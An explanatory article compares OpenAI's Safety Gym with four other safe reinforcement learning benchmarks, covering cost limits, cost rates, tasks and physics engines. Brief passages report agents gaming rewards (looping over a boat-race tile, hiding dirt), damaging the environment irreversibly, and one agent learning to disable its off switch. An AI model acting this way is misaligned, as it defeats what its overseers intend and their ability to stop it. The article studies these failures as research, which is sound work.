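# OpenAI Safety Gym compared with other safe exploration benchmarks

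## What is safe exploration, and how does Safety Gym test it?

Safety Gym is a collection of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released on 21 November 2019. Researchers use it to measure whether a reinforcement learning agent can learn a task while keeping unsafe events within a set limit. Several other benchmarks are also meant to measure safety in reinforcement learning, and their scores are easy to confuse with Safety Gym's unless you know what each benchmark counts and over what period.

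Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. It picks actions using a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions and, in current work, is usually a neural network. Training runs through many episodes, each an attempt from a new starting position, and the sum of rewards over one episode is called the return. After each batch of experience, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

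### The problem with trial and error

An agent that learns by trial and error will try some actions that do harm. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping unsafe events rare or absent while the agent learns. *Safety Gym* (2019), the post in which OpenAI announced the suite, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and could hit someone working nearby. A barrier or an automatic shut-off would prevent this, but such simple fixes will not always work for systems that operate under a wider range of conditions.

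Most reinforcement learning has so far taken place in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper that introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected this to change. They argued that very complex systems, especially interactions between people and AI, would be so hard to simulate that developers would start training in the real world. The need for safe exploration depends largely on that forecast, because if a simulator is accurate enough, accidents during training do not matter and only the finished policy's behaviour does.

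Researchers had also not agreed on what "safe" should mean. Some called an agent safe if it could always get back to any state it had left. Others preferred agents whose total reward varied little. Ray and colleagues rejected both as general definitions. Requiring every action to be reversible rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones, and a measure based on total reward combines how well the agent does its task with how much damage it causes. They proposed that the field standardise on constraints.

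### A limit instead of a fine

The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Alongside the reward *r*, the environment gives out a second signal, the cost *c*, which marks unsafe events. The designer picks a cost limit *d*. In the form that Ray and colleagues used for their experiments, the problem over an episode of *T* steps is:

maximise E[ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T ] over all policies, subject to E[ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_T ] ≤ *d*

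E stands for the expected value, the average over many episodes. The agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost per episode at or below *d*. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but the Safety Gym experiments combine all costs into one.

Safety Gym's standard protocol limits the average cost across episodes, so a single episode can exceed the limit. With *d* at 25, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth still satisfies the constraint. Ray and colleagues mention some stricter constraints, which cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level, or the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, or the cost in every state.

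Why not simply subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens? OpenAI illustrated the difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the fares are high enough, reckless driving pays. With a constraint, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. (Algorithms that adjust the penalty in this way are known as Lagrangian methods.)

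Ray and colleagues identify two problems with using penalties to make an agent safe. First, the designer has to guess the size of the penalty, because no formula can derive it from the desired level of safety before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may be unable to learn anything. Second, even a penalty that would eventually produce a safe policy does not address the requirement to stay safe throughout training.

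A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, but as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, it does not provide a method for reaching one safely or a way to score how safely an algorithm got there. Safety during training therefore depends on the algorithm, and a benchmark has to measure it separately from the quality of the final policy.

Critics also object that somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it badly. On this view, constraints only move the alignment problem (getting an agent to do what its users intend) from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues replied that techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They conjectured that a learned cost would carry over between tasks better than a learned reward, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Programmers wrote Safety Gym's costs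 by hand, and the experiments do not test this conjecture.

### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

Every Safety Gym environment gives one robot one task in a cluttered space. Safety Gym includes three ready-made robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards and backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling third, so it has to coordinate both motors even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, twelve in all, and has to learn to walk before it can attempt its task.

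The tasks are Goal, Button and Push, and each comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and serves for checking that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 adds some unsafe elements and level 2 packs them densely. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments, of which the 18 at levels 1 and 2 carry constraints. (OpenAI's announcement speaks of two levels of difficulty, apparently leaving out level 0.)

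| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost at level 1 | What incurs cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of goal positions | Hazards; one vase is present but free to hit | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Pressing whichever button is currently highlighted | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | Pushing a box to a series of goal positions | Hazards; one pillar is present but free to hit | More hazards, and pillars |

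The five unsafe elements pose different difficulties. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through with no physical effect, but doing so incurs a cost. Vases are small, light blocks that represent fragile objects, and touching or moving one incurs a cost. Pillars are rigid and fixed in place. Buttons are difficult because the same button can be the goal at one moment and forbidden the next. Gremlins move, so the robot has to avoid their path as well as their current position.

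In all of Safety Gym's benchmark environments, the cost is 1 on any step in which something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Brushing against a vase adds the same cost as running into a gremlin, and doing both in one step still adds only 1.

The robots sense these objects mainly through simulated lidar. Real lidar measures distance by sending out beams of light, but Safety Gym's default version, "pseudo-lidar", calculates the direction and distance of each object and fills in the readings directly. Each lidar divides the full circle around the robot into equal sectors, called bins, and responds to a single kind of object, so the agent never has to tell a hazard from a vase. According to the suite's documentation, reproduced in *Safety Gym* on the software index Ecosyste.ms, each bin also leaks a little signal into its neighbours, which prevents the readings from jumping when an object crosses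 from one bin to the next.

Safety Gym randomises the layout at the start of every episode, so memorising one safe route does not help an agent. If the randomly placed objects conflict, the program starts again until it finds a valid arrangement. Ray and colleagues chose this design because agents could succeed in many earlier benchmarks with little or no ability to generalise.

### One step of PointGoal1

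PointGoal1, which combines the Point robot with the Goal task at level 1, is one of Safety Gym's simplest constrained environments. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, keeps the task, and its documentation page *Goal* lists eight hazards and one vase scattered over a square three units on each side.

At each step the agent receives 60 numbers. Twelve come from the robot's own motion sensors, a count that *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also gives. The other 48 come from three lidars with 16 bins each, one for the goal, one for hazards and one for vases. A bin reads 0 if it contains nothing within 3 units, and the reading rises towards 1 as an object gets closer. A hazard 1.5 units away produces a reading of about 0.5. Navigation is much easier with the goal lidar than with a camera. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based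 Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), which runs the same task from images, notes that an agent with lidar has the goal's direction immediately, even when the goal is out of view.

The agent responds with two numbers between −1 and 1, one for each actuator. The simulator then advances the physics by ten small increments, and the program calculates the reward and cost. Under the settings in *engine.py*, which holds most of Safety Gym's code, the reward equals how much closer the robot has moved to the goal, plus 1 if it has arrived. For example, a robot that moves from 1.50 to 1.48 units away earns 0.02, while backing away by the same amount would earn it −0.02. When the robot comes within 0.3 units of the goal's centre, it receives the extra 1, and a new goal appears elsewhere while the hazards stay where they are.

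The cost for each step is 1 if the robot's position is inside any hazard circle, and 0 otherwise. Bumping the vase adds no cost at this level. A hazard does not slow the robot, reduce its reward or end the episode, so when one lies between the robot and the goal, an agent that ignores costs does best by going straight through it. Costs add up over time, so a robot that takes 20 steps to cross a hazard incurs a cost of 20. The episode ends after 1,000 steps. Every episode starts with a cost of zero, because the code checks the starting cost and halts with an error if it is anything else.

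### How the protocol scores a training run

Ray and colleagues recommend recording the final policy's average return and average cost per episode. They also recommend recording the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps taken.

Safety Gym's environments do not come with a cost limit, because *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats that as the human designer's decision. The paper's own experiments limit the average cost per episode to *d* = 25. The cost rate is the total cost over training divided by the total number of steps. Since each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the limit is equivalent to a cost rate of at most 25 / 1,000 = 0.025. In PointGoal1, this allows the robot to be inside hazards for 2.5 per cent of the time.

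Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps, so an algorithm that exactly meets the target takes 250,000 unsafe steps over a full run. For Doggo, which trained for 100 million steps, the figure is 2.5 million. An agent therefore counts as safe in Safety Gym if it keeps its unsafe steps within a set limit, even if it still has accidents. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms that keep no memory of old experience must continue to have unsafe experiences to learn about them.

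*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" but gives several reasons for it. Cost rate tracks what people care about, since a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, it can be compared between runs of different lengths. It also includes every cost, while some alternatives count only the excess over the limit. The paper favors counting every cost because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. Cost rate is also easy to convert to the cost limit.

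Ray and colleagues admit that the cost rate, as an average, hides how cost varies during a run. An algorithm that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode has a cost rate of 0.025, and so does one that swings between 0 and 50, though the unstable one is clearly worse. They also concede that a much longer run can average away bad behaviour early on. This can happen within a run of ordinary length too. Ten million steps make 10,000 episodes, and an agent that incurs a cost of 100, four times the limit, in each of the first 2,500 and none thereafter also has a cost rate of exactly 0.025. For a robot learning among people, those first 2,500 episodes would matter most. They are visible only in the curve of cost over time, which Ray and colleagues plot next to the summary figures.

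The protocol ranks any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it. Among agents that keep it after equal amounts of training, one ranks above another if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. Applied literally, the first rule would rank a PointGoal1 robot that never moves, and so incurs no cost, above one that reaches goal after goal at an average cost of 26. Other comparison rules may suit other situations, according to the Safety Gym paper.

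Scores must be normalised before algorithms can be compared across environments, since a good return in one task may be a poor one in another. Ray and colleagues divide each return and cost rate by the figure for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, in the same environment. They also divide the constraint violation, meaning the excess over the limit, by PPO's. A normalised cost rate of 0.5 means the agent took half as many unsafe steps as PPO. They then average the results over environments and repeated runs. For laboratories with little computing power, they suggest a subset of six environments that includes every robot, task and constrained level.

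### The other four suites

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published AI Safety Gridworlds in 2017 to illustrate a range of AI safety problems in small grid puzzles, only one of which they designated for safe exploration. Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the Real-World RL suite in 2020 to test in simulation how learning algorithms handle the difficulties of physical systems, such as delays and noisy sensors. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built safe-control-gym to let researchers compare reinforcement learning with control engineering methods on equal terms. Sven Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym, whose code repository dates from March 2021 (Ecosyste.ms, *Bullet Safety Gym*), runs robot tasks like Safety Gym's on the open-source Bullet physics engine. It mainly tests whether a policy meets its constraints after training.

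## What does each benchmark count as unsafe, and when does it count?

A safety score depends on which events count as unsafe and which part of training or later use the count covers. Safety Gym adds a cost of 1 for every step with an unsafe event, limits the average total cost per episode and reports the cost rate over all of training. The other four suites differ from it on one or both points, so the same behaviour can pass on one suite and fail on another.

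### AI Safety Gridworlds

DeepMind's suite has nine environments, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves one cell at a time for up to 100 steps. The suite covers eight safety problems, such as whether an agent learns to disable its own off switch and whether it behaves differently when nobody is supervising it. The environment for safe exploration is island navigation.

In island navigation, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. The robot is not waterproof, so stepping into the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step, the agent receives its distance to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. This distance must stay above zero even during learning, so a single step into the water counts as a violation.

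*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment, with 20 runs per algorithm, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the island, both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither has a mechanism for using the distance reading, so both ignored it. Rainbow also starts by choosing every action at random and reduces the randomness over 900,000 steps, so early falls were to be expected. The experiment shows what happens when an algorithm ignores the constraint, so it doesn't measure how hard the constraint would be for an algorithm that tried to obey it.

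Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode would make no sense here. A fall ends the episode, so an episode can contain at most one unsafe step, and an agent that drowned every time would still be far below the limit.

Five of the other environments pose what Leike and colleagues call specification problems, in which the reward only partly captures what the designers want. The performance function scores what they do want, and the agent never sees it. In the boat race, for example, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise, while the performance function measures its progress around the track. A2C and Rainbow both learned to move back and forth over the same tile, which earns as much reward as racing. In another environment, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the performance function deducts 5 points for leaving the box against a wall and 10 for leaving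 it in a corner. Both algorithms took the shorter route and pushed the box where it could not be retrieved. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) reports that A2C learned to disable the off switch, but Rainbow did not.

In the island environment, the performance function is the same as the reward, and the researchers counted steps into the water separately. The agent in this suite's safe exploration test therefore has all the information it needs to avoid the water.

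The performance function also gives credit for finishing the task, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely. Safety Gym's ranking rule, by contrast, places a motionless robot above any robot that exceeds the cost limit.

### The Real-World RL suite

Most of Safety Gym's costs protect things around the robot. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, instead chose constraints that keep a robot from damaging itself. Each constraint is a yes-or-no test. The simplest of their four robots is the cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it, which the agent has to swing up and balance by moving the cart. It has three constraints:

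- *slider_pos*: *x*_l < *x* < *x*_r. The cart's position *x* must stay between two points on the track.
- *slider_accel*: *ẍ* < *A*_max. The cart's acceleration must stay below a maximum.
- *balance_velocity*: |*θ*| > *θ*_L or *θ̇* < *θ̇*_V. Here *θ* is the pole's angle from upright and *θ̇* is the speed at which it turns.

The third constraint holds if either half is true. While the pole hangs down or swings low, its angle is larger than *θ*_L, so it may turn at any speed. Once it comes within *θ*_L of upright, it must turn slowly, so an agent that swings the pole quickly through the top breaks the constraint.

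The other robots are a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. All three have limits on joint angles and joint speeds and must keep their bodies upright. The quadruped and the humanoid also have a limit on the force on their feet, and the humanoid has limits on the force on its head and torso. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues count violations of each constraint separately, whereas the Safety Gym experiments merge all unsafe events into one cost.

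The *safety_coeff* setting controls how strict the constraints are, from 0 (hardest to satisfy) to 1 (easiest). Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents that ignore the constraints and counted their violations on all four robots. After learning had levelled off, the agents averaged more violations with coefficients closer to 0. Violations were also spread unevenly within an episode, and on the cart-pole they were most frequent while the cart was swinging back and forth.

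These agents ignored the constraints, so the coefficient could not have changed their behavior. The extra violations came from moving the limits. Violation counts from this suite are therefore comparable only if the experiments used the same coefficient.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues do not separate training from testing in the suite's experiments, reasoning that a real machine has no separate practice mode. They count the policy's violations as it learns and set no limit on violations above which an agent fails.

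### Bullet-Safety-Gym

Bullet-Safety-Gym is the closest of the four to Safety Gym. It also has a cost signal and a limit on the average cost per episode. Gronauer (2022), in the technical report *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, describes four tasks:

- In Circle, the agent moves around a circle and incurs a cost for leaving a safety zone.
- In Gather, it collects apples and incurs a cost for touching bombs.
- In Reach, it travels to a series of goals and incurs a cost for touching obstacles, some solid and some not.
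- In Run, it runs down an avenue and incurs a cost for crossing the boundaries or exceeding a speed limit.

The cost limit is 25 in Circle and Run and 0.2 in Gather. In Reach it is 10, except for the four-legged Ant robot, whose limit is 25. These numbers are hard to compare with Safety Gym's because episodes differ in length. In Circle, the Ball robot's episodes last at most 250 steps and the Ant's 1,000, but both robots have a limit of 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, the Ball may spend a tenth of a full episode outside the zone and the Ant only a fortieth. On the same assumption, the limit in Gather allows about one contact with a bomb in every five episodes.

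The benchmarks differ more in when they count violations. Gronauer ignores all violations during training and checks only whether the finished policy meets the limit, because many developers train a policy in simulation, then transfer it to a real robot, and care about whether it is safe when it leaves the simulator. The technical report expressly excludes safe exploration from its scope, although researchers could use the environments to study it.

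The policy used in the final test differs slightly from the one used in training. During training, the program adds random noise to the actions so that the agent explores, and reduces the noise towards zero. It switches the noise off for the test. Gronauer also looked at the training curves and found that all five algorithms violated constraints during training. He concludes that algorithms of this kind may be unsuitable for real robots that must always satisfy their constraints.

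### safe-control-gym

The strictest written rule for robots is in Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), *safe-control-gym*. Each constraint is a function *c* of the system's state *x* and the control input *u*, and it has to satisfy

*c*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) ≤ 0 at every step *i* of the episode.

Suppose a cart must stay within one metre of the centre of its track. The constraint is *c* = |*x*| − 1. At 0.8 metres, *c* is −0.2, which is allowed, and at 1.1 metres it is 0.1, which is a violation. Unlike a cost of 0 or 1, *c* also shows how far the cart is inside or outside the limit.

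The control input is the controller's command, such as the force on the cart or the thrust of a small drone's motors. A limit on this input can make an action unsafe even if the machine touches nothing and stays where it should. Yuan and colleagues list Safety Gym, the Real-World RL suite and AI Safety Gridworlds as constraining only states.

The rule applies at every step, but the published score is the fraction of time that a controller spends in violation, which Yuan and colleagues plot against the amount of data it has learned from. This fraction resembles Safety Gym's cost rate, except that each point on the curve describes a controller at one stage of learning, while the cost rate covers the whole run up to that stage.

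| Suite | What counts as unsafe | Rule or measure | When it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Entering hazards, touching forbidden objects | Average cost per episode at most *d*; cost rate | Final policy for the limit, all of training for the cost rate |
| AI Safety Gridworlds (island navigation) | Entering water | Distance to water above zero | Every step, including during learning |
| Real-World RL suite | Breaking limits on position, movement, posture or force | Number of violations of each constraint | During training and after learning levels off |
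| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Leaving a zone, touching bombs or obstacles, speeding | Average cost per episode at most 25, 10 or 0.2 | End of training only |
| safe-control-gym | States or control inputs outside their limits | *c*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0; fraction of time in violation | Every step |

### One training run under different rules

An invented training run shows how much the timing matters. An agent trains for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with a cost limit *d* of 25. It incurs a cost of 80 in each of the first 5,000 episodes and 20 in each of the last 5,000.

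Under Bullet-Safety-Gym's criterion, the agent passes, because its final policy has a cost of 20. The cost rate gives a different picture:

(5,000 × 80 + 5,000 × 20) / 10,000,000 = 500,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.05

The agent took twice as many unsafe steps as the target of 0.025 allows. Under a rule that applies at every step, like the one on the island, it fails all 10,000 episodes. The finished policy passed the first test, but it would also fail under this rule because it takes 20 unsafe steps per episode.

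Suppose a second agent incurs a cost of 24 in every episode from the beginning. Its cost rate over training is 0.024, less than half the first agent's. Under Bullet-Safety-Gym's criterion, both agents are safe, and the one with the higher return ranks first.

Early harm counts for less in the average over a longer run, so the first agent could also bring its cost rate down to 0.025 by following the 5,000 bad episodes with 55,000 episodes at a cost of 20 each.

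*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prevents this by calling learning safe only if every policy the agent tries has an expected cost within the limit. The first agent fails that test for half of its training, and later good behaviour cannot make up for it. Individual episodes may still exceed the limit, because the definition applies to each policy's average cost.

### What an average leaves out

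Limits on expected cost are still the most common choice, which is why *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster benchmark, adopted one. It counts a final policy as safe if its average cost is below 25 and reports violations during training separately.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the cost of the worst episodes on Safety-Gymnasium, which such an average can hide. They ran trained policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each and calculated the average cost of the worst ten. On PointGoal1, CPO averaged a cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. Across three navigation tasks, the worst episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, and no policy kept them within it.

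Most of the policies behind those figures also broke the ordinary limit, so the average did not hide their bad episodes. CPO kept to the limit, but its return was 2.9, while the best algorithms reached about 25. The clearest examples of policies that are safe on average but dangerous at their worst therefore barely do the task. Tetteh and Fleming also trained for only a million steps, a tenth of what Ray and colleagues used for the same robot, and most of their results come from three runs each.

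Stricter constraints did not solve the problem on PointGoal1. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but the worst episodes stayed above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming had more success with robots that must run without exceeding a speed limit. Several algorithms kept even their worst episodes within the limit, and the robots still ran well. They suggest that success depends on whether an agent can regularly produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. However, all their successes were in running tasks and all their failures in navigation, so the cause remains uncertain.

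One alternative is to limit the probability that anything goes wrong. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a constraint that requires the system to stay within a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − *δ*. A low enough limit on expected cost can guarantee this, but the two constraints are not equivalent. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed the expected cost. A designer could therefore guarantee that 95 per cent of episodes have no unsafe steps by setting *d* to 0.05, which is 500 times stricter than 25. But that limit would also reject a policy that is safe in 99 episodes out of 100 and incurs a cost of 100 in the other, because its average cost is 1.

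An even stricter limit must hold with probability 1, so no episode may exceed it. An episode can still include some unsafe steps, as long as their total stays within the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a separate problem from the usual one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes this kind of limit from a rule that applies at each time step, which researchers have used for problems such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

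An algorithm built for one of these rules may score poorly under another. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Safety-Gymnasium, which scores accumulated cost, to test two algorithms that treat each violation as a threat to survival. Both incurred much less cost than an algorithm that ignores cost, but on PointGoal neither met the cost limit after a million steps.

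Safety-Gymnasium can still be useful for studying stricter forms of safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) used it to test filters, which check each action and replace dangerous ones before the robot carries them out. The filters greatly reduced violations during training, in some cases to none, and the filtered agents performed at least as well as standard constrained algorithms. The approach needs a filter that blocks dangerous actions without blocking actions the task requires.

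### Who decides what is unsafe?

All of these rules depend on somebody having correctly written down what is unsafe. In PointGoal1, the cost function leaves out the vase, so a robot that runs into it in every episode can have a perfect safety record. Leike and colleagues use a similar example, a robot that should move a box without breaking a vase on the way, and argue that listing every such constraint by hand is laborious and unreliable.

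Such gaps underlie the objection that constraints only move the alignment problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn costs from people. They also argue for keeping costs and rewards separate because learning algorithms tend to need less data when they can exploit a problem's structure, and dividing instructions into things to do and things not to do provides such structure.

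Later work has taken up the idea of learning costs from people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) aims to learn both the cost function and its limit from human preferences. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) infers constraints from expert behaviour, but warns that if the agent finds a highly rewarding course of action that no expert demonstrated, the learned constraints may not establish whether it is safe, and the agent may take it anyway. Learning costs from people reduces the need to specify every cost by hand, but mistakes remain likely in unfamiliar situations.

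Safety Gym cannot detect a badly chosen cost function, because it scores agents with the same one they train on. The hidden performance function in AI Safety Gridworlds is meant to expose such mistakes. Leike and colleagues defend judging agents by a standard they cannot see on the grounds that designers of real systems will often specify the wrong thing, and that an agent could still do well through, for example, a general preference for reversible actions or asking people for feedback. They also consider specification problems more urgent than problems like safe exploration. An agent that falls in the water earns less reward and so has a reason to improve, but a faulty reward gives it no reason to correct the fault.

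A constraint can close a loophole that the designer knows about. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a cleaning agent could raise its reward by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. The researchers wrote a cost specifically for these two tricks and hid the true objective from the agent. The method also relied on stored demonstrations of good behaviour. When an earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote them, the agent's performance on the true objective fell back towards that of an agent without constraints. A cost function offers no protection against loopholes that nobody has noticed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward.

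## How close are the physics and the tasks to real machines?

All five suites run in simulation. Whether their safety scores carry over to a physical robot depends on how the simulator computes motion, which machine it models and which real-world faults it includes.

### The physics engines

AI Safety Gridworlds has no physics, so it doesn't simulate momentum or friction. The other four suites use a physics engine, a program that computes how simulated bodies move and collide. Safety Gym and the Real-World RL suite use MuJoCo, while Bullet-Safety-Gym and safe-control-gym use Bullet through its Python interface, PyBullet.

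Developers who chose Bullet did so because of its licence and did not argue that it was more accurate. MuJoCo was proprietary when Safety Gym came out, and most similar frameworks depended on it. Gronauer gives this as the original motive for Bullet-Safety-Gym, reasoning that free software makes results easier to reproduce and compare. Yuan and colleagues also wanted an open-source engine. DeepMind then bought MuJoCo and announced that it would publish the source code in 2022. In January of that year, Gronauer acknowledged in a footnote that most frameworks had become free to use, which removed the original motive for building the suite.

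A version of MuJoCo now also runs on graphics processors. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used it to train agents for up to 200 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. That is 20 times as many steps as Ray and colleagues used for Safety Gym's Point and Car robots.

### The machines

Safety Gym's Point, Car and Doggo are simplified robots. Two of Bullet-Safety-Gym's four agents have real counterparts. Car is modeled on the MIT RaceCar, a four-wheeled research vehicle, but its controls are simplified to a steering angle and one target speed for all the wheels. Drone is modeled on the AscTec Hummingbird, and the agent sets the speed of each of its four rotors. The other two are Ball, a sphere that the agent moves by applying a force, and Ant, which has a torso and four legs with two motors each.

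The Real-World RL suite ranges from the cart-pole, with five observations and one control, to a humanoid with 67 observations and 21 controls. A more complicated body is not always harder to control. The quadruped has 12 controls and the two-legged walker has six, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that the quadruped learned to walk in fewer episodes because four legs are more stable.

The original safe-control-gym has the simplest machines: a cart-pole and a quadrotor that can move only up and down or only within a vertical plane. The up-and-down version obeys one short equation,

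*z̈* = *T*/*m* − *g*,

where *z̈* is the upward acceleration, *T* the total thrust, *m* the mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A real quadrotor can fly like this if its motors cancel out any sideways force or rotation. The controller has to hold the machine steady or make it follow a set path, and there are no objects to find or avoid.

### Three kinds of realism

A simulation can be realistic in its surroundings, its faults or what the designer knows about the machine. Safety Gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym vary the surroundings from one episode to the next. The Real-World RL suite adds faults such as late commands and broken sensors. In safe-control-gym, the controller can also receive a prior model, meaning equations for the machine's motion, possibly with wrong values for quantities such as its mass. Engineers often have such equations for a real machine, but the other suites do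 not supply them.

| Suite | Engine | What can vary | Disturbances | Prior model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | MuJoCo | Layout | Adversaries | No |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | None | Starting state, reward | Changed dynamics, adversaries | No |
| Real-World RL suite | MuJoCo | Starting state, body | Observations, commands, rewards | No |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Bullet | Layout | None described | No |
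| safe-control-gym | Bullet | Starting state, body | Observations, commands, outside forces | Yes |

Most of these entries come from a feature table by Yuan and colleagues, who built safe-control-gym. They naturally chose columns in which their own suite does well, and theirs is the only one with a prior model. They left out Bullet-Safety-Gym, so its row comes from Gronauer's report. Safety Gym rearranges the obstacles, which demands much more of an agent than starting a cart in a different position, but the table lists both as "initial state". The table also has no separate entry for delays or failed sensors. The Real-World RL suite simulates both, and Yuan and colleagues list neither among their own suite's disturbances.

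### Late commands and broken sensors

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured how much such faults matter. They trained D4PG and DMPO, two leading algorithms of the time, on four tasks: swinging up the cart-pole and walking with each of the other three robots. They repeated each 30,000-episode run with five random seeds.

Performance fell as delays in commands or observations grew longer. Delayed rewards did less harm. On most tasks, performance didn't drop much until rewards were delayed by about 100 steps, because the algorithm could still link rewards to the actions that produced them. Performance on the humanoid task dropped sooner.

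Sensors that stuck at their last value or dropped out and sent a default value also made the final policies worse. At low failure rates, stuck sensors did less damage than dropouts. Adding meaningless extra readings made little difference to final performance.

The researchers also trained D4PG without any faults and then changed physical properties such as the length of the pole or the friction of the ground. In many cases the policy failed completely. When they varied these properties during training, the agent learned more slowly as the range widened.

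The suite's combined challenge applies many of these faults at once. In the easy version, commands and observations arrive three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Sensors have a 1 per cent chance of sticking and a 1 per cent chance of dropping out, each for one step. The easy version also adds some random noise and varies the length of the cart-pole's pole by up to a tenth. The table gives the average return for D4PG, then DMPO.

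| Version | Cart-pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 860 / 859 | 983 / 978 | 999 / 998 | 934 / 788 |
| Easy | 482 / 464 | 514 / 474 | 788 / 568 | 103 / 1 |
| Medium | 175 / 156 | 75 / 65 | 268 / 180 | 1 / 1 |
| Hard | 108 / 138 | 60 / 63 | 281 / 145 | 1 / 1 |

Each easy fault on its own left performance close to its best. Together, they roughly halved the return on the cart-pole and the walker, and the humanoid lost almost all of its return. The agents had trained with the faults present, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the drop.

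Neither algorithm had any special way to handle faults, and simple remedies may exist. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention earlier work on a robot vehicle with slow brakes, in which the agent was also given a record of recent events so it could learn the delay.

The combined challenge leaves out the safety constraints. Its scores show how badly the robots walked or balanced, but not how often they would break the constraints, since a robot that can barely walk might break them more or less often than a good one. The faults also don't cover everything that can go wrong on hardware. In *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, the post that announced the suite, Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) expected further difficulties in moving from simulation to real use.

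### How much is a prior model worth?

Yuan and colleagues used safe-control-gym to compare reinforcement learning with GP-MPC, a controller that starts with equations for how the machine moves. GP-MPC uses these equations to predict where different sequences of commands would take the machine. It picks the best sequence that respects the constraints, carries out the first command and then plans again. As it collects data, it fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the errors in its predictions. It also stays further from the limits when its predictions are uncertain.

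It was compared with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, which learn by trial and error without equations describing how the system moves. The two tasks were to balance the cart-pole and to fly the two-dimensional quadrotor along a set path.

PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to perform as well as untrained GP-MPC. GP-MPC reached its best performance with a tenth or less of the data that PPO and SAC used. With enough training, both did about as well as GP-MPC on the cart-pole, and PPO also caught up on the quadrotor.

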